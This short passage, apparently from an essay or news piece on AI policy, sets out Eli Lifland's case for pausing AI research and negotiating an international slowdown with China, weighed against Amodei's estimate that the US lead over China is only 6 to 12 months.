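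Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

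The US can take a few extra months for safety research without an agreement, if that is enough time. If the research needs five years, even a 90-day wait for every new model would be far too short, and a longer pause by the US alone would let China catch up before the research was done.
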